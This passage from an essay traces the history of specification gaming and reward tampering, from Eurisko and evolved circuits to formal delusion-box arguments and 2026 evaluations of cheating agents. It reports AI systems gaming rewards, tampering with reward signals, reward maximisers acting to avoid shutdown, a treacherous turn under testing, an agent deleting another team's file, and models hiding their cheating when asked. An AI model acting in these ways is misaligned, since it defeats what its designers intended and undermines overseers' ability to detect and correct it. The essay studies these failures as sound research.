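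Lenat described both a bug and its fix. The later version leaves out the fix, so readers who know only that version see an open problem. This omission matters more than the change from conjectures to rules. Retelling the story as "an AI learned to cheat" also wrongly presents it as a case of a system exploiting its designers. H59 was one component exploiting the rest of Eurisko, and the program as a whole gained nothing. Omohundro is careful about this distinction because he expects an advanced AI to police its own components.

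Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the same paper, uses an imaginary chess robot instead. The robot keeps a count of its wins in a register. If its goal is to make that number as big as possible, it can increment the register without playing chess. Omohundro proposes defining the goal in terms of what the designer wants to happen in the world.

In their 2012 paper on machine ethics, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm brought back the genie that Samuel had dismissed. They asked readers to imagine an enormously powerful, literal-minded genie that would carry out whatever moral theory they gave it, and to see how badly each theory would turn out. They argued that human values are hard to write down, relying mainly on such thought experiments in moral philosophy and on research on human motivation. The crew of 101 has little bearing on that argument.

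Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) used two of the early cases. It lists Eurisko's Traveller victory in a table of game-playing programs, as a milestone in capability. It also describes a circuit that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002. They were evolving circuits on a real circuit board to produce an oscillating signal, and one successful circuit seemed to have no way of producing one. It was acting as a radio, using the board's metal tracks as an aerial and amplifying signals from nearby computers.

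Bostrom told this story while discussing whether people could make powerful AI safe by building it as a tool, with no goals of its own. He argued that a powerful search can return an unexpected and dangerous plan even if the search program is not an agent. The radio circuit fits that argument because Bird and Layzell's search program had no goals. For his central examples of a goal going wrong, however, Bostrom used hypothetical cases, such as an AI that is told to make people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent grins.

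Amodei and colleagues used the radio circuit again in 2016, this time as evidence that reward hacking was a general problem in machine learning. None of these writers seems to have used Dantzig's vinegar or the circling cyclist, although both are better documented than the tank detector. Those two stories reached a wider audience in AI safety mainly after the 2018 collections.

### Agents that tamper with their own rewards

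Two papers from a 2011 conference took up tampering mathematically. Both started from agents like Hutter's idealised AIXI, which would need unlimited computing power.

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* began with how such an agent chooses an action. It considers every possible future history h and maximises

Σ P(h | action) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)

where P(h | action) is the probability of that history and the r's are the rewards in it. The designer's purpose appears nowhere in this formula. If the agent can seize control of whatever produces the rewards, and that yields a higher total than doing the task, it will seize control.

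Dewey proposed replacing the rewards with uncertainty about what the designer wants. The agent has a set of possible utility functions U and maximises

Σ P(h | action) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

where P(U | h) is how likely each U is to be the right one, given what has happened. Suppose a cleaning robot thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that people want clean rooms and a 20 per cent chance that they want a high number on its room counter. Cleaning one room scores 1 on the first possibility and 0.1 on the second, an average of 0.82. Tampering with the counter scores 0 and 1, an average of 0.2, so the robot cleans. (The numbers are invented.) But the designer still has to supply the rule that turns evidence into probabilities, and a careless rule could favour the counter.

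In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave an agent a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses. The agent could program the box to change its observations in any way, including the reward. Ring and Orseau then asked which agents would use it.

An agent that maximises reward would use a box that let it set the reward it sees. Suppose the largest possible reward is 1 per step, and doing its task earns 0.6 on average. With a discount factor of 0.99, working forever is worth 60, and setting the box to show a reward of 1 forever is worth 100. The agent can then lose reward only if something stops it. A 1 per cent chance of being switched off at each step would cut the total from 100 to about 50, so the agent can improve its total only by making itself more likely to keep running. Ring and Orseau concluded that, under reasonable assumptions,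 a reward-maximising agent would behave exactly like one whose only task was to survive.

Two other agents would use the box. One had an explicit goal, but it was stated in terms of the agent's observations, so false observations satisfied it. The other tried to predict what it would observe next, and the box could make that perfectly predictable. Only an agent that sought knowledge would leave the box alone, because it could learn nothing from observations it had written itself. Omohundro's remedy therefore seems harder to apply, because a designer may want to define a goal in terms of the world, but the agent knows the world only through its observations.

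These arguments are deductions about idealised agents, so they do not depend on whether the anecdotes are true. The anecdotes do not confirm them either, since the agents in the 2011 papers tamper because they foresee the result, whereas Lenat's H59 had no foresight.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the case that links the early failures to AI risk makes three claims:

1. Optimisers exploit gaps between the objective and what the designer wants.
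2. Objectives almost always have such gaps.
3. Stronger optimisers find more of them.

If all three claims are true, specification gaming should get worse as AI becomes more capable, unless designers improve their objectives at least as fast. Most of the early cases are relevant to the first two claims, but each usually supports one better than the other.

| Case | Claim it supports best | Why |
|---|---|---|
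| Dantzig's bouillon cubes | Objectives have gaps | Everybody knew about the salt, but nobody had written down a limit |
| Eurisko's crew of 101 | Optimisers exploit gaps | A harmless rounding rule became an advantage once a program searched the designs |
| H59 | Optimisers exploit gaps | The rule got a near-perfect rating for no useful work |
| The circling cyclist | Objectives have gaps | Two researchers who knew the task well left out one penalty |
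| Feldt's landings | Optimisers exploit gaps | The whole population soon used the same fault |
| The radio circuit | Objectives have gaps | The experiment did not rule out signals from nearby computers |

The record supports the first two claims well. One doubtful story makes little difference, because so many others show the same thing in unrelated systems. These stories show that gaps are common, but not that every objective has one. For example, the cyclist's original reward for staying upright had no obvious loophole.

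A simple argument supports the third claim. Suppose one candidate in every 1,000 exploits a loophole and outscores every candidate that does not. A search that tries 10 candidates at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding a loophole. The chance rises to 63 per cent with 1,000 candidates, and a search of 10,000 is practically certain to find one. A designer who ran only the smallest search would probably think the objective was fine.

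The early cases test this claim poorly, because hardly anyone ran a weak and a strong optimiser on the same faulty objective. The few comparisons that exist give mixed results. GDW's own linear programming model had missed the fleets that Eurisko found, which favours the claim, but the runner-up in 1981 had worked out a similar fleet without Eurisko. The simplex method barely improved on Stigler's hand calculation, and its solution was no stranger than his. In the ring of junctions, a more far-sighted agent circles while a less far-sighted one rides straight to the goal. But the cyclist in the actual experiment may have circled because it had not learned well enough, in which case a better learner would have stopped.

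Better evidence came in 2022, when Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents of varying ability on deliberately faulty rewards. The more capable agents often scored higher on the faulty reward and lower on the true one. In some cases the true score dropped sharply once ability passed a threshold.

Even if all three claims are true, disaster does not follow. A stronger optimiser could find more loopholes and still do no more damage than a vibrating soccer robot. Writers on AI risk took the rest of the argument from other work. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable AI need not have sensible aims. Omohundro argued that such a system would resist being switched off and would acquire resources, whatever its goal. The early cases do not support these premises, and nobody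 reports that Eurisko or the cyclist made itself harder to fix.

### "They noticed it and fixed it"

A sceptic could reasonably object that these stories are reassuring. Dantzig capped the bouillon at three cubes, Feldt repaired his simulator, and Randløv and Alstrøm got their cyclist to the goal. As far as the accounts show, the repairs took little effort and nobody was hurt. On this view, this is ordinary engineering, and each bad objective shows only that somebody made a mistake.

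Amodei and colleagues answered the last part of this objection. They argued that bad objectives have general causes, such as measures that stop tracking the intended goal when strongly optimized, and that these causes are worth studying in their own right. They also expected workable hacks to be more likely when the agent and its available strategies are more complex, much as longer programs have more bugs.

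The more important reply is that every repair depended on somebody noticing the fault. People noticed most of these failures because the result was absurd or much too good. Feldt became suspicious because nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once. If the same fault had made his programs only slightly better than legitimate ones, he might well have published the results. Ofria noticed the problem with his organisms because he was watching their copying speeds, and even then his first repair failed.

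We also cannot tell from the record how often people failed to notice a failure, because those cases never became anecdotes. The anecdotes will therefore make designers look vigilant, however careless they were.

Wiener had already added that people have to notice a problem in time. An off switch is of little use to someone who does not know when to press it. In his bottle factory example, the owner discovers the problem six months after he should have stopped production. Wiener compared people in this position to patients with ataxia, who have healthy muscles but cannot stand because they do not sense where their limbs are.

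Yudkowsky's tank detector and Bostrom's "treacherous turn" extend the reply to failures that tests do not reveal. The tank detector passes its test by accident. In a treacherous turn, an AI behaves well while it is weak because it understands that people would otherwise correct it, and it stops behaving well once they no longer can. The closest early parallel is Ofria's organisms, which looked slow only in the test. They show that behaviour can differ under testing, but because they did not understand the test, they are not evidence about whether an AI would plan to behave differently.

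This reply refutes the claim that easy repairs prove the problem harmless, but it does not show that hidden failures are common. Some failures that escape inspection appear when people use the result, as when Jakobi and colleagues moved their networks onto a real robot. How reassuring that is depends on how much harm a failure does at that point.

### Cheating by current models

Recent tests support the concern about noticing cheating more clearly than the claim that stronger optimisers cheat more. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. The rates run from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, an agent asked to free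 up space in a shared cache deleted a file of about 9 gigabytes that another team was still using. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it checked for cheating in cybersecurity tests attempted it at least some of the time. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear trend with capability, and suggests that how developers train a model matters a great deal. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Catching a cheat may not be enough to stop it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work, and 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the same cheat.
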